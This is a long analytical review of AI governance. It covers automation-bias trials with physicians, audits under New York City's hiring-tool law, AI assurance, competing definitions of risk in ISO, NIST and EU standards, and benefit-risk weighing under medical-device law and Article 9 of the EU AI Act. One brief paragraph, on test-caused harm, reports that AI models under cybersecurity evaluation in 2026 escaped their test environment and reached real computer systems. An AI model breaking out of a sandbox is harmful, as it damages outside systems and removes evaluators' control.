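An overseer can also fail by accepting wrong answers. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following an AI system's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

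The experiment shows that even experts may not notice when a system they have come to trust starts making mistakes. We can't infer from it how often a real product would mislead doctors, because the researchers wrote the ratings themselves and made 30% of the later ones wrong.

Training people to evaluate AI output critically doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included this training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the group that received correct advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

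The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a different experiment that does, a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without any.

Over-reliance may be weaker in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers tried to tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. They did little better than chance, which they take as strong evidence that the physicians had not simply copied the AI. However, if the chatbot had no effect on physicians' decisions, it also did not improve them.

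The design of a tool can help people judge its advice. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. The signal gave physicians new information about which answers were wrong, so part of the gain may have come from the extra models rather than from closer attention.

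### Do explanations help?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, even though explanations are supposed to let people see when an AI system is wrong.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and offered a reason. Only 10 of the 74 published studies told participants the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, people can't learn which explanations to trust, and participants who saw explanations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone ($g=-0.31$). With feedback they tended to do better ($g=0.30$), though that estimate is uncertain.

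None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could account for the pattern. If feedback is the cause, explanations can do less in practice, where feedback can be slow. A radiologist, for example, may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer.

The form of an explanation may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, helped little. When the diagnosis at the top of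 the list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% when a wrong diagnosis came with step-by-step reasoning.

Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4's diagnoses were right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% for the first item on its list. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where step-by-step reasoning had the most room to help, and a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured it. Unlike the readable models that Rudin recommends, GPT-4 explained its answers in generated text that may not reflect how it reached them.

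### What audits have changed

Organisations can't rely on a system to have a property unless they know it does. Assurance means gathering and judging evidence that a system has the properties claimed for it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) calls the goal "justified trust" and divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results against standards or other benchmarks, and communicating them to the people who need to know. Assurance methods range from impact assessments, which suit effects that are hard to quantify, to formal verification, which often uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a requirement.

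A bias audit is one kind of assurance, and New York City has made it compulsory for certain automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, employers may use these tools only if an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit, including an impact ratio for each racial group and sex, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

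Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these summaries and found 116 audits from the law's first 16 months. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

The missing audits don't prove that companies broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An outsider can't tell whether a company without an audit is exempt or in violation, a situation earlier researchers called "null compliance". The law also has no pass mark, and as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, it creates no obligations for an employer whose audit finds a disparity. An employer could therefore comply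 fully without changing how it hires.

The audits are often weak evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Missing data can hide a large disparity. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but the auditor leaves out 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 150, and the ratio 0.6. The share of published ratios that could be below 0.8 is 70% under that extreme assumption, and 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others. Some audits used invented test data, including applicant scores from a random-number generator, so they did not measure how the tool treats real people.

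The city has done little to enforce the law. New York State's Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit of the responsible city agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

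None of this research compares hiring before and after the law, so the law's effect on discrimination is unknown. The law is also a poor test of audit duties in general, because one with a clear definition of which tools it covers, a pass mark, a public register and active inspectors might change employers' behaviour much more.

### Does assurance lead to trust and adoption?

The UK government argues that assurance builds trust in AI, which makes organisations and consumers more willing to use it. The argument is plausible, since a buyer who can't tell good systems from bad ones may avoid them all. The government also has an economic interest in the argument. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) values the country's assurance industry at about £1 billion and predicts that it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035.

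Official approval can increase adoption of medical devices by enabling payment and sales, even if the evidence behind it is thin and nobody has examined it. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that US reimbursement policies cover FDA-cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they improve patients' health, and that other countries often treat clearance as enough reason to use a device.

People also trust AI without any assurance. The radiologists in Dratsch's study came to rely on an unknown product after ten correct ratings. In the Pakistani trial, about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Such users need assurance less than they need to know when to distrust a system.

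Poor assurance could make that harder. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of bias, but the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. The UK roadmap says the quality of assurance services is "currently unclear" and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could result in harm.

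Even good assurance can increase total harm if it increases use. If assurance halves a tool's rate of harmful errors but three times as many hospitals adopt the tool, it will cause 50% more harm in total. Patients may still be better off if the tool replaces something worse, but checking this requires comparing the tool with what the hospitals used before.

### When testing causes harm

Safety tests can themselves cause harm. In 2026, AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests reached real computer systems outside the test environment.

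To learn whether a model can attack a network, an evaluator usually has to let it try. A more capable model can do more damage if the test environment isn't properly sealed. Evaluators therefore need to manage the risks of a test as they would for any other use of the model, and weigh any harm the test causes against the harm it is meant to prevent.

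## Does risk mean only harm, or gain as well?

Standards bodies define risk either as the probability of harm combined with its severity, or as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. The EU AI Act uses the harm-only definition, while NIST's framework starts from the two-sided one, so managing risk includes looking for benefits under NIST's definition but not the EU's. The two traditions also differ over whose gains and losses count, which can matter more in practice.

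### Risk to an organisation's objectives

The two-sided meaning comes from ISO 31000, a guide to risk management that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote for organisations of every kind. The current edition dates from 2018. In the guide, a risk is anything uncertain that could help or hinder an organisation in meeting the objectives it has chosen.

ISO explains in a companion vocabulary, *Risk management* (2022), that its definitions are broader than those in other documents because organisations increasingly use the same processes to manage opportunities and threats. It accepts that a particular field may need to replace these definitions with its own.

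Many other ISO standards use a shorter version, "effect of uncertainty". ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces it from ISO's standard on health and safety at work. An effect is a deviation, in either direction, from what the organisation expected, and uncertainty is a lack of information about an event, its consequences or its likelihood.

Strictly speaking, the two-sided meaning of risk covers uncertain gains, not benefits in general. Suppose a company expects new software to save €400,000 a year, but the actual figure could be anywhere from €200,000 to €600,000. Saving less than expected and saving more are both risks in this sense. If the company knew it would save exactly €400,000, there would be no risk, although the expected benefit would be the same.

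### Risk to people whom a product may hurt

The harm-only meaning comes from product safety. ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), set it out in Guide 51, their advice to people who write safety standards. This meaning suits product safety because a child playing with a toy has no say in the manufacturer's objectives and needs protection whatever those objectives are.

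Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk in the same way. Evas (2024), in *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, a presentation for the European Commission, explains that the definition matches Guide 51 and other EU product laws. The Act is one of 26 such laws, which cover products including machinery, toys and medical devices. Evas expressly contrasts this definition with the two-sided one, which counts gains as well as harms.

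The definition does not fix a formula for combining probability and severity. One common choice is to multiply them for each kind of harm and add up the results:

$$R=\sum_i p_i s_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of harm $i$ and $s_i$ is its severity. No term can be negative, so no benefit can lower the total. If consequences can be good as well as bad, some terms can be negative, and anyone who adds them all up lets gains cancel harms.

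A safety regulator can still take benefits into account, but only at a later step. Article 9 of the AI Act requires companies to judge whether the risk that remains after protective measures (the residual risk) is acceptable. Whether a system's benefits may influence that judgement is a separate question from what risk means.

### One hiring tool, two assessments

Suppose a firm uses an AI tool to screen applicants for 100 jobs, and 1,000 of the applicants are qualified. The tool saves the firm €400,000 a year in staff time but wrongly rejects 100 of the qualified applicants. The firm can still fill every job from the other 900, and it estimates a 2% chance each year of losing a €1 million legal claim, an expected cost of €20,000.

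The tool's developer then offers an improvement, for €50,000 a year, that would halve wrongful rejections. Suppose it would also halve the chance of a legal claim.

| | Firm managing risk to its profits | Developer managing risk to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Saving of €400,000 | A gain to pursue | Not part of the risk |
| 100 wrongful rejections | Matter only through the €20,000 expected cost of claims | The harm to reduce |
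| Improvement costing €50,000 | Not worth buying, because it saves only €10,000 | Prevents half of the harm |

Most of this difference comes from whose interests count. If the firm made fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, it would have to consider the wrongful rejections directly, even under ISO 31000. But the firm chooses its objectives, while product-safety law protects people whatever those objectives are. Evas gives recruitment as an example of a high-risk use under the AI Act.

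However, some wrongful rejections might not count as harm under the Act, because its risk-management rules concern health, safety and fundamental rights. If the tool wrongly rejected far more women than men, it would raise an obvious question of discrimination, but it is harder to say whether random errors would count as harm.

Defining risk as harm alone can also hide an improvement. Suppose the firm's human recruiters used to wrongly reject 200 of the 1,000 qualified applicants, and the tool has halved that number. A list of the harms the tool causes would include 100 wrongful rejections but not the 100 it prevented. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of its framework that defines risk, NIST says that managing the risks of systems meant to assist or replace people requires some human baseline for comparison. It adds that such comparisons are difficult because AI systems and people perform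 tasks differently.

### NIST uses both meanings

NIST's main definition, adapted from ISO 31000, describes risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be positive, negative or both. But NIST gives a separate definition for negative impacts, adapted from a US government policy on managing information. Under that definition, risk depends on how much harm an event would do and how likely it is, which is almost the same as the definition in the AI Act.

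NIST acknowledges that risk management generally deals with negative impacts, and says its own framework also offers ways to find "opportunities to maximize positive impacts". But in its section on trustworthiness, NIST says that risk management efforts should prioritise minimising negative impacts. It also tells organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system when severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present. They should resume only when they can manage the risks sufficiently, and NIST makes no exception for systems with large benefits.

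NIST warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt can waste scarce resources.

NIST also departs from ISO 31000's focus on the organisation. The harms NIST lists can affect individuals, communities, society and the environment as well as the organisation, and it describes benefits almost as broadly. But where no law or established guideline applies, NIST leaves each organisation to define a reasonable risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST notes that residual risk directly affects users and other people. In the hiring example, applicants would bear most of the consequences of the risk tolerance the firm set.

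### Why Europe is writing its own standard

ISO and the IEC published two relevant standards in 2023, the year before the EU adopted the AI Act. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its work on AI.

European officials judged that neither standard was suitable for the Act. In the second half of the Commission presentation, Josep Soler Garrido of its Joint Research Centre gave four reasons. The standards' objectives and terms, including the definition of risk, differed from the Act's. They dealt mainly with organisations, with little on products, they contained more guidance than requirements, and they did not cover some of the Act's technical requirements.

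The focus on organisations is probably the most serious of these problems. The hiring firm could have clear policies, trained staff and regular reviews, and still use a tool that discriminates. A certificate for good management is only indirect evidence about a particular product. Guidance is also a poor basis for checking compliance, because a company can consider a recommendation and decide not to follow it.

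A later standard, ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), gives guidance on assessing how AI systems affect individuals and society, and covers benefits as well as harms. An assessor can therefore count gains without putting the organisation's own objectives first, two issues that the older definitions don't separate. For the hiring tool, the benefits would include the 100 applicants who no longer lose their chance of a job, as well as the €400,000 saving.

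The Commission asked Europe's main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that fit the Act. Their draft on risk, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026; prEN 18228), went to national standards bodies for comment in May. It uses the harm-only meaning of risk and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and counts damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only when that damage can affect one of these. The hiring firm's savings and legal bills would therefore both fall outside the standard.

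The draft even defines "risk management" differently. ISO 31000, as NIST quotes it, defines it as coordinated activities to "direct and control an organization with regard to risk". CEN-CENELEC define it as continuously analysing, evaluating, controlling and monitoring risk throughout the life of an AI system. They adapted this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 63, which deals with safety in standards for medical devices. They also took the idea of a risk management file, the records this work produces, from the main standard on medical-device risk. Europe has therefore chosen ISO's safety tradition over its tradition of organisational management, rather than rejecting ISO's approach as a whole.

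The harm-only definition doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable. The draft would require providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't set the levels itself. Two providers could therefore agree on the probability and severity of a harm but disagree about whether to sell the system.

### Is "positive risk" a useful idea?

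Risk specialists disagree about whether a possible gain should count as a risk. In its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST calls strategic opportunities "positive risks" and asks organisations to include them in discussions of cybersecurity risk.

The main argument for the term is that gains and losses often come from the same uncertainty. A hospital that buys a new tool for reading scans may detect more or fewer cancers than it expected. It would learn more about both possibilities from one trial, so it makes sense to study them together. A risk manager whose job is only to prevent losses also has little reason to support a change that would probably help patients but could go wrong.

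The main argument against the two-sided meaning of risk is that it makes ordinary instructions ambiguous. Suppose one tool will certainly save a firm €100,000, while another will save between €300,000 and €500,000. In the two-sided meaning, the second tool is riskier because its results are less certain, even though it will save at least €200,000 more. A manager who took an instruction to "reduce risk" literally would choose the wrong tool. In the harm-only meaning, the uncertainty about savings would be irrelevant, and the manager would compare how much harm each tool might do.

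Using "risk" for both harm and gain also makes it easier to offset one person's harm against another's gain. A report that the hiring tool has a favourable overall risk could mean that the owner's savings outweigh the applicants' losses. As supporters of the two-sided meaning can point out, it doesn't require anyone to add harms and gains together, but a company that reports them separately loses much of the reason for using one word.

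ISO's own usage is awkward. Its standard on health and safety at work defines risk as a positive or negative deviation, but also uses the phrase "risks and opportunities". If risks already include opportunities, "and opportunities" is redundant, and ISO had to include a note explaining what the phrase covers.

The two-sided approach has the practical advantage of encouraging people to study gains and losses together, but they can do that without calling both "risk". Separate words make it clearer who gains and who loses, which is especially useful for AI systems because the organisation that benefits is often not the one harmed.

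### Where the revisions stand

The 2015 edition of ISO 9001, ISO's widely used standard for quality management, dealt with risks and opportunities together. According to the training company Omnex (2026), the new edition has a separate clause for each. Organisations must analyse risks for their potential negative impacts, and identify and evaluate opportunities to improve performance. The certification company LRQA reported in *ISO 9001 revision update* that the final vote was complete and that the new edition would be published on 16 September 2026.

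This is some evidence that standards writers find the distinction useful even when an organisation is managing its own affairs. It is weaker evidence that they have abandoned the two-sided meaning, since an organisation can handle two things in separate clauses without redefining either. DNV's *The draft ISO 9001:2026 has been released* (2025) described the draft's changes for companies as "quite moderate".

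ISO 31000 is at an earlier stage. The committee's vote on a draft of the third edition opened on 7 January 2026, according to the project's entry in ISO's *Risk management* (2026), and the comment period had closed by 1 March. The 2018 edition remains in force, and the project's listed scope is still risk faced by organisations.

The same committee plans a guide that would go further. ISO says it covers the risks and opportunities that organisations face, those they cause, and those that society as a whole faces. The German standards body DIN lists what appears to be the same project under the number ISO 31011, with a start date in February, in *Management System to address risks and opportunities* (2026). If the hiring firm followed such a guide, it would consider the rejected applicants even if they had no effect on its profits. But the guide would set no requirements, so it would not give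 those applicants the protection that product-safety law aims to provide.

According to NIST's announcement, the draft revision of its framework keeps the four functions of version 1.0 (govern, map, measure and manage). The White House instructions that NIST lists for the revision do not mention the definition of risk or the aim of maximising positive impacts.

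## Which laws weigh an AI system's benefits against its risks?

Medical-device law in the EU and the US requires weighing a device's benefits to patients against the harm it may do them. California's privacy rules require a similar comparison from businesses, and US federal agencies must record the expected benefits of the AI systems that most affect people. The EU AI Act has no such requirement for the companies it regulates, but they must reduce the risks of certain AI systems until the remaining risk is acceptable. Lawyers disagree about whether a system's benefits can help make a risk acceptable.

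A law may call for a cost-benefit analysis, which compares what a protective measure costs with the harm it prevents, or a benefit-risk analysis, which compares the good a system does with its residual risk. Most of the rules below call for a benefit-risk analysis.

| Rule | Who weighs | Whose benefits count | If the risks are greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | The manufacturer, usually with outside review | Patients and users | The manufacturer may not sell the device |
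| US premarket approval of medical devices | The FDA | Patients | The FDA refuses approval |
| California's privacy risk assessments | The business | The people whose data it uses, the business, other stakeholders and the public | The business is meant to restrict or stop the activity |
| US budget office memo M-25-21 | The federal agency | The agency's mission and the public | The agency must stop using a system that fails the memo's minimum practices |

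### Medical devices in Europe

Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, sets safety requirements for devices. Under point 1, a device's risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety. Under point 8, manufacturers must minimise all known and foreseeable risks, and any remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients or users. Point 2 requires manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit–risk ratio".

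Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, use an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with electric current, to illustrate the limit on how far a manufacturer must reduce risk. Lowering the unit's power makes it less dangerous, but below a certain level it no longer works, so the manufacturer doesn't have to lower the power that far. Weighing benefits against risks can also prevent a manufacturer from selling a device it has made as safe as possible, if the remaining risk is too high for the good the device does.

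The manufacturer uses clinical evidence to compare the system's benefits with its risks. For most diagnostic software, a notified body then reviews this comparison. A notified body is an organisation that a government has authorised to certify products.

Financial savings don't count as a benefit, so saving a hospital €300,000 a year in radiologists' time can't make up for tumours that a tool misses. The European Commission has also refused to accept expense as a reason for manufacturers to leave a risk in place. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that in 2010 it objected to the international standard on medical-device risk because the standard allowed such reasoning. ISO then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk as far as possible, whatever the cost. Notified bodies complained that this made it unclear when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks, and some consultants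 advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document.

Cost and health are also harder to separate than this rule implies. A safeguard that makes a device too expensive for hospitals to buy deprives patients of the device's benefits. ISO accepts this in its guidance but warns manufacturers not to use cost to excuse unnecessary risk.

### Three American rules

In the US, federal law requires the FDA itself to weigh the probable health benefit of using a device against the probable risk of injury or illness when a manufacturer seeks premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices. The FDA makes a similar judgement about new kinds of lower-risk device. Its guidance covers how large, likely and lasting the benefits are, how uncertain the evidence is, what alternatives patients have and how much risk they are willing to accept.

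Most AI devices, however, take the 510(k) route. On this route, the FDA may compare a device's benefits and risks with those of a similar device already on sale if their technology differs, but it does not decide from scratch whether devices of that kind do more good than harm. The clearest American requirement to weigh benefits therefore applies in full to few AI products.

California's rules, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require a business to carry out a risk assessment before it sells personal information, for example, or uses automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the activity if the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits. The business weighs these itself and can count its own gains as benefits, so a self-interested assessment could justify a lot of risk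 to privacy. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that they began before 2026 and still carry on.

The White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern federal agencies' own use of AI. Before an agency relies on AI as the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, it must write an impact assessment that covers potential harms and expected benefits, such as lower costs, shorter waits or less danger to life. A responsible official must accept the remaining risk. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet the memo's minimum practices, such as testing and monitoring, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. So the duty to stop depends more on whether the agency has followed those practices than on a direct comparison of benefits and risks.

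### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider has to manage risk, which here means only potential harm, for as long as the system is in use.

The provider begins by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For a hiring tool, one risk is that it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. The provider then estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, both when recruiters use the tool as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. A recruiter might, for example, reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. Once the tool is on sale, the provider also has to evaluate any new risks that show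 up in data on its use.

Next, the provider must eliminate or reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, for example by retraining the model on better data. For risks that it can't eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate, such as a second review of borderline cases. It must also give employers information and, if they need it, training. Finally, it judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. If not, it must reduce the risk further, and it can't put the tool on the market until the risk is acceptable.

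The Act does not define "reasonably", so it is unclear how hard a provider has to look for risks. Some lawyers would borrow a rule from the economics of negligence that compares the cost of a search with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a test costs €40,000 and has a 1% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cause €10 million of harm. The expected saving is €100,000, so the provider should run the test. If the fault would cause only €1 million of harm, the expected saving is €10,000 and the provider could skip the test.

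The Act also doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. The draft European standard doesn't set a level either, so the provider has to decide. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider also certifies its own compliance.

Regulators and courts may review that judgement later, when they know what went wrong. People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened, so a provider that made a sensible decision could look careless. Some scholars therefore want courts to treat providers the way courts in many countries treat company directors, by examining how the decision was made and not only how it turned out.

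### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's 2021 proposal closely followed the wording of the medical-device rules, including the duty to reduce risks "as far as possible". But it left out the definition that keeps this duty from overriding a device's benefits. The European Parliament proposed softer wording in June 2023, and the EU adopted some of it in the final 2024 text.

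| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| Measures to adopt | Suitable | Appropriate and targeted | Appropriate and targeted |
| Reduction through design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| Residual risk | Judged acceptable | Reasonably judged to be acceptable | Judged to be acceptable |
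| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |

Some lawyers conclude that the EU gave up the strict standard and opened the way for cost-benefit analysis, but the wording only partly supports this. A measure's technical feasibility doesn't depend on its price, so a literal reading could still require a provider to spend €10 million to prevent €10,000 of harm. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had noticed this problem in Parliament's draft. They thought the draft's other references to reasonableness would limit what "technically feasible" required, but the final text dropped one of the most important, the word "reasonably" in the judgement of residual risk.

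Article 9 still contains some softer language. It covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. It also directs providers to aim for an "appropriate balance" when they carry out measures to meet the Act's requirements. A provider can cite both passages against an unreasonably expensive safeguard, but neither mentions the system's benefits.

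### When the duties apply

Article 9 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. When European Parliament Research last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025), in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

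A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that a company starts selling to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 9 for years.

Medical devices are due to come under both the AI Act and the device rules, although the trade body MedTech Europe had wanted manufacturers to deal with AI risks through the device rules alone (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The 2026 amendments partly meet this request by requiring the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where providers can skip parts of Articles 9 to 15 because other product law protects people at least as well.

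LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a separate Commission proposal that could remove medical devices from most of the Act. The proposal was still pending in September 2026, when the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing and certification companies, warned against it in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). If it is adopted, the explicit benefit-risk test in the device rules will matter more for medical AI than Article 9 does.

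### Can benefits make a risk acceptable?

In *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk*, Prainsack and Forgó (2024) object that the Act concentrates on risk and neglects benefits. They think this could hold back systems whose value to the public outweighs their risks. They reject the claim that regulation in itself stifles innovation, and they aren't asking for weaker rules. They also point out that some innovation has made investors richer without helping society. They want regulators to examine who benefits and who is harmed, which could count for or against a system.

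Article 7 of the Act requires the Commission to consider how large and how likely a use's benefits are for individuals, groups and society before adding it to the high-risk list. This strengthens the view that Article 9 excludes benefits, because it shows that the legislators knew how to write benefits into a test and didn't do so in Article 9. Parliament had proposed a requirement to weigh risk management measures against a system's potential benefits, but the final text doesn't contain it.

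Lawyers who favour a broader reading start from the word "acceptable", which has no fixed meaning. People accept the risk of an operation that may save their lives but would refuse the same risk for a haircut. Article 1 also makes supporting innovation one of the Act's purposes, and a reading that kept useful systems off the market would work against that purpose. The medical-device rules can support either side. They too require manufacturers to judge residual risk acceptable, taking benefits into account. But they mention benefits expressly, which suggests that the word "acceptable" alone would not cover them.

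Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote before the EU had settled the text, so they mainly argue about what the law should be. They propose the standard of reasonableness from negligence law, which considers how likely a harm is, how serious it is, what a precaution costs and how much it reduces the usefulness of the activity. Their example is a speed limit of five kilometres per hour, which would prevent many deaths, but which no country imposes because it would make cars nearly useless. They add that AI may do the most good in fields where mistakes are most dangerous, such as medicine and the courts, so a rule that considers only danger could block some of the most valuable systems.

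They also see a serious objection to this approach, because companies would do the weighing and have an interest in spending less on safety. In 2023 Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would therefore not give cost and risk equal weight. They suggest excusing a provider only from measures whose burden is grossly out of proportion to the risk, a rule safety engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable". They also want regulators and the people affected to have a say in what counts as acceptable.

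### A test in two steps

Since the Act became law, some scholars have proposed reading Article 9 as a test in two steps. The provider first does a cost-benefit analysis of each protective measure, and adopts the measure if

$$c+u<r,$$

where $c$ is what the measure costs, $u$ is the usefulness that the system loses because of it, and $r$ is the expected harm that it prevents. The provider then does a benefit-risk analysis of the whole system, comparing the residual risk with the system's usefulness to society.

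Suppose a provider sells an AI tool that helps employers decide on bonuses, and unfair decisions are expected to cause €200,000 of harm a year. Having a person review disputed decisions would cost €30,000 plus €10,000 in delayed payments and prevent €80,000 of harm, so the provider should adopt it. Reviewing all the other decisions as well would cost another €90,000 and prevent another €50,000 of harm, so the first step doesn't require it. The residual risk is then €120,000 a year. If the tool's usefulness is worth only €100,000 a year, it fails the second step even though it has every safeguard that was worth the money. A medical tool with the same residual risk and €2 million of usefulness would pass.

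The second step can stop the sale of a system that does more harm than good, which cost-benefit analysis of measures can't do. Treating a boating accessory differently from a tool that diagnoses disease also makes sense, although the Act may class both as high-risk. But if the bonus tool saved employers €500,000, it would pass because its total benefits would exceed its total harm, even though employees would still bear €120,000 of harm. The proposal refers to usefulness to society, so it would need a rule about how far an employer's savings count towards that.

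The first step fits the law better than the second. Article 9 requires "appropriate" measures, and a measure that ruins a system for little gain in safety is hard to call appropriate. The second step works only if "acceptable" includes a comparison that the legislators wrote into other rules but left out of Article 9. It may be good policy, but a provider that relied on it would take a legal risk until a court accepted that reading.

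### Fundamental rights

Weighing benefits against risks is most problematic when fundamental rights are at stake. Some legal scholars argue that conduct either violates a right or doesn't, and that a violation does not become lawful because many other people benefit. They also warn that risk analysis can hide serious harm to a few people by adding up effects across a whole population.

Suppose a hospital replaces its method of finding cancer with an AI tool. Each year the tool finds 300 more cancers in most of the population but 30 fewer in an ethnic minority. The hospital finds 270 more cancers overall, so the tool would pass a simple benefit-risk analysis. But 30 people, all from the minority, now miss a diagnosis they would have had under the old method.

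The objection is right about such totals, but EU law is less absolute than the objection implies. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit many rights if the limit serves a legitimate public aim, goes no further than necessary and leaves the essence of the right intact. For example, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, which restricts freedom of expression. The EU defends this restriction as proportionate, partly because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people.

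This also weighs benefits against risks, but under conditions that simply adding them up doesn't impose. For the cancer tool, it would mean checking whether most of the 300 extra diagnoses could be kept without losing the 30. The provider might train the tool on more scans from minority patients, or the hospital might keep using the old method for them until the provider had done so. If either would work, the overall gain doesn't justify the disparity. A provider could respect this by first ruling out designs that violate rights, then weighing the benefits and risks of the rest.

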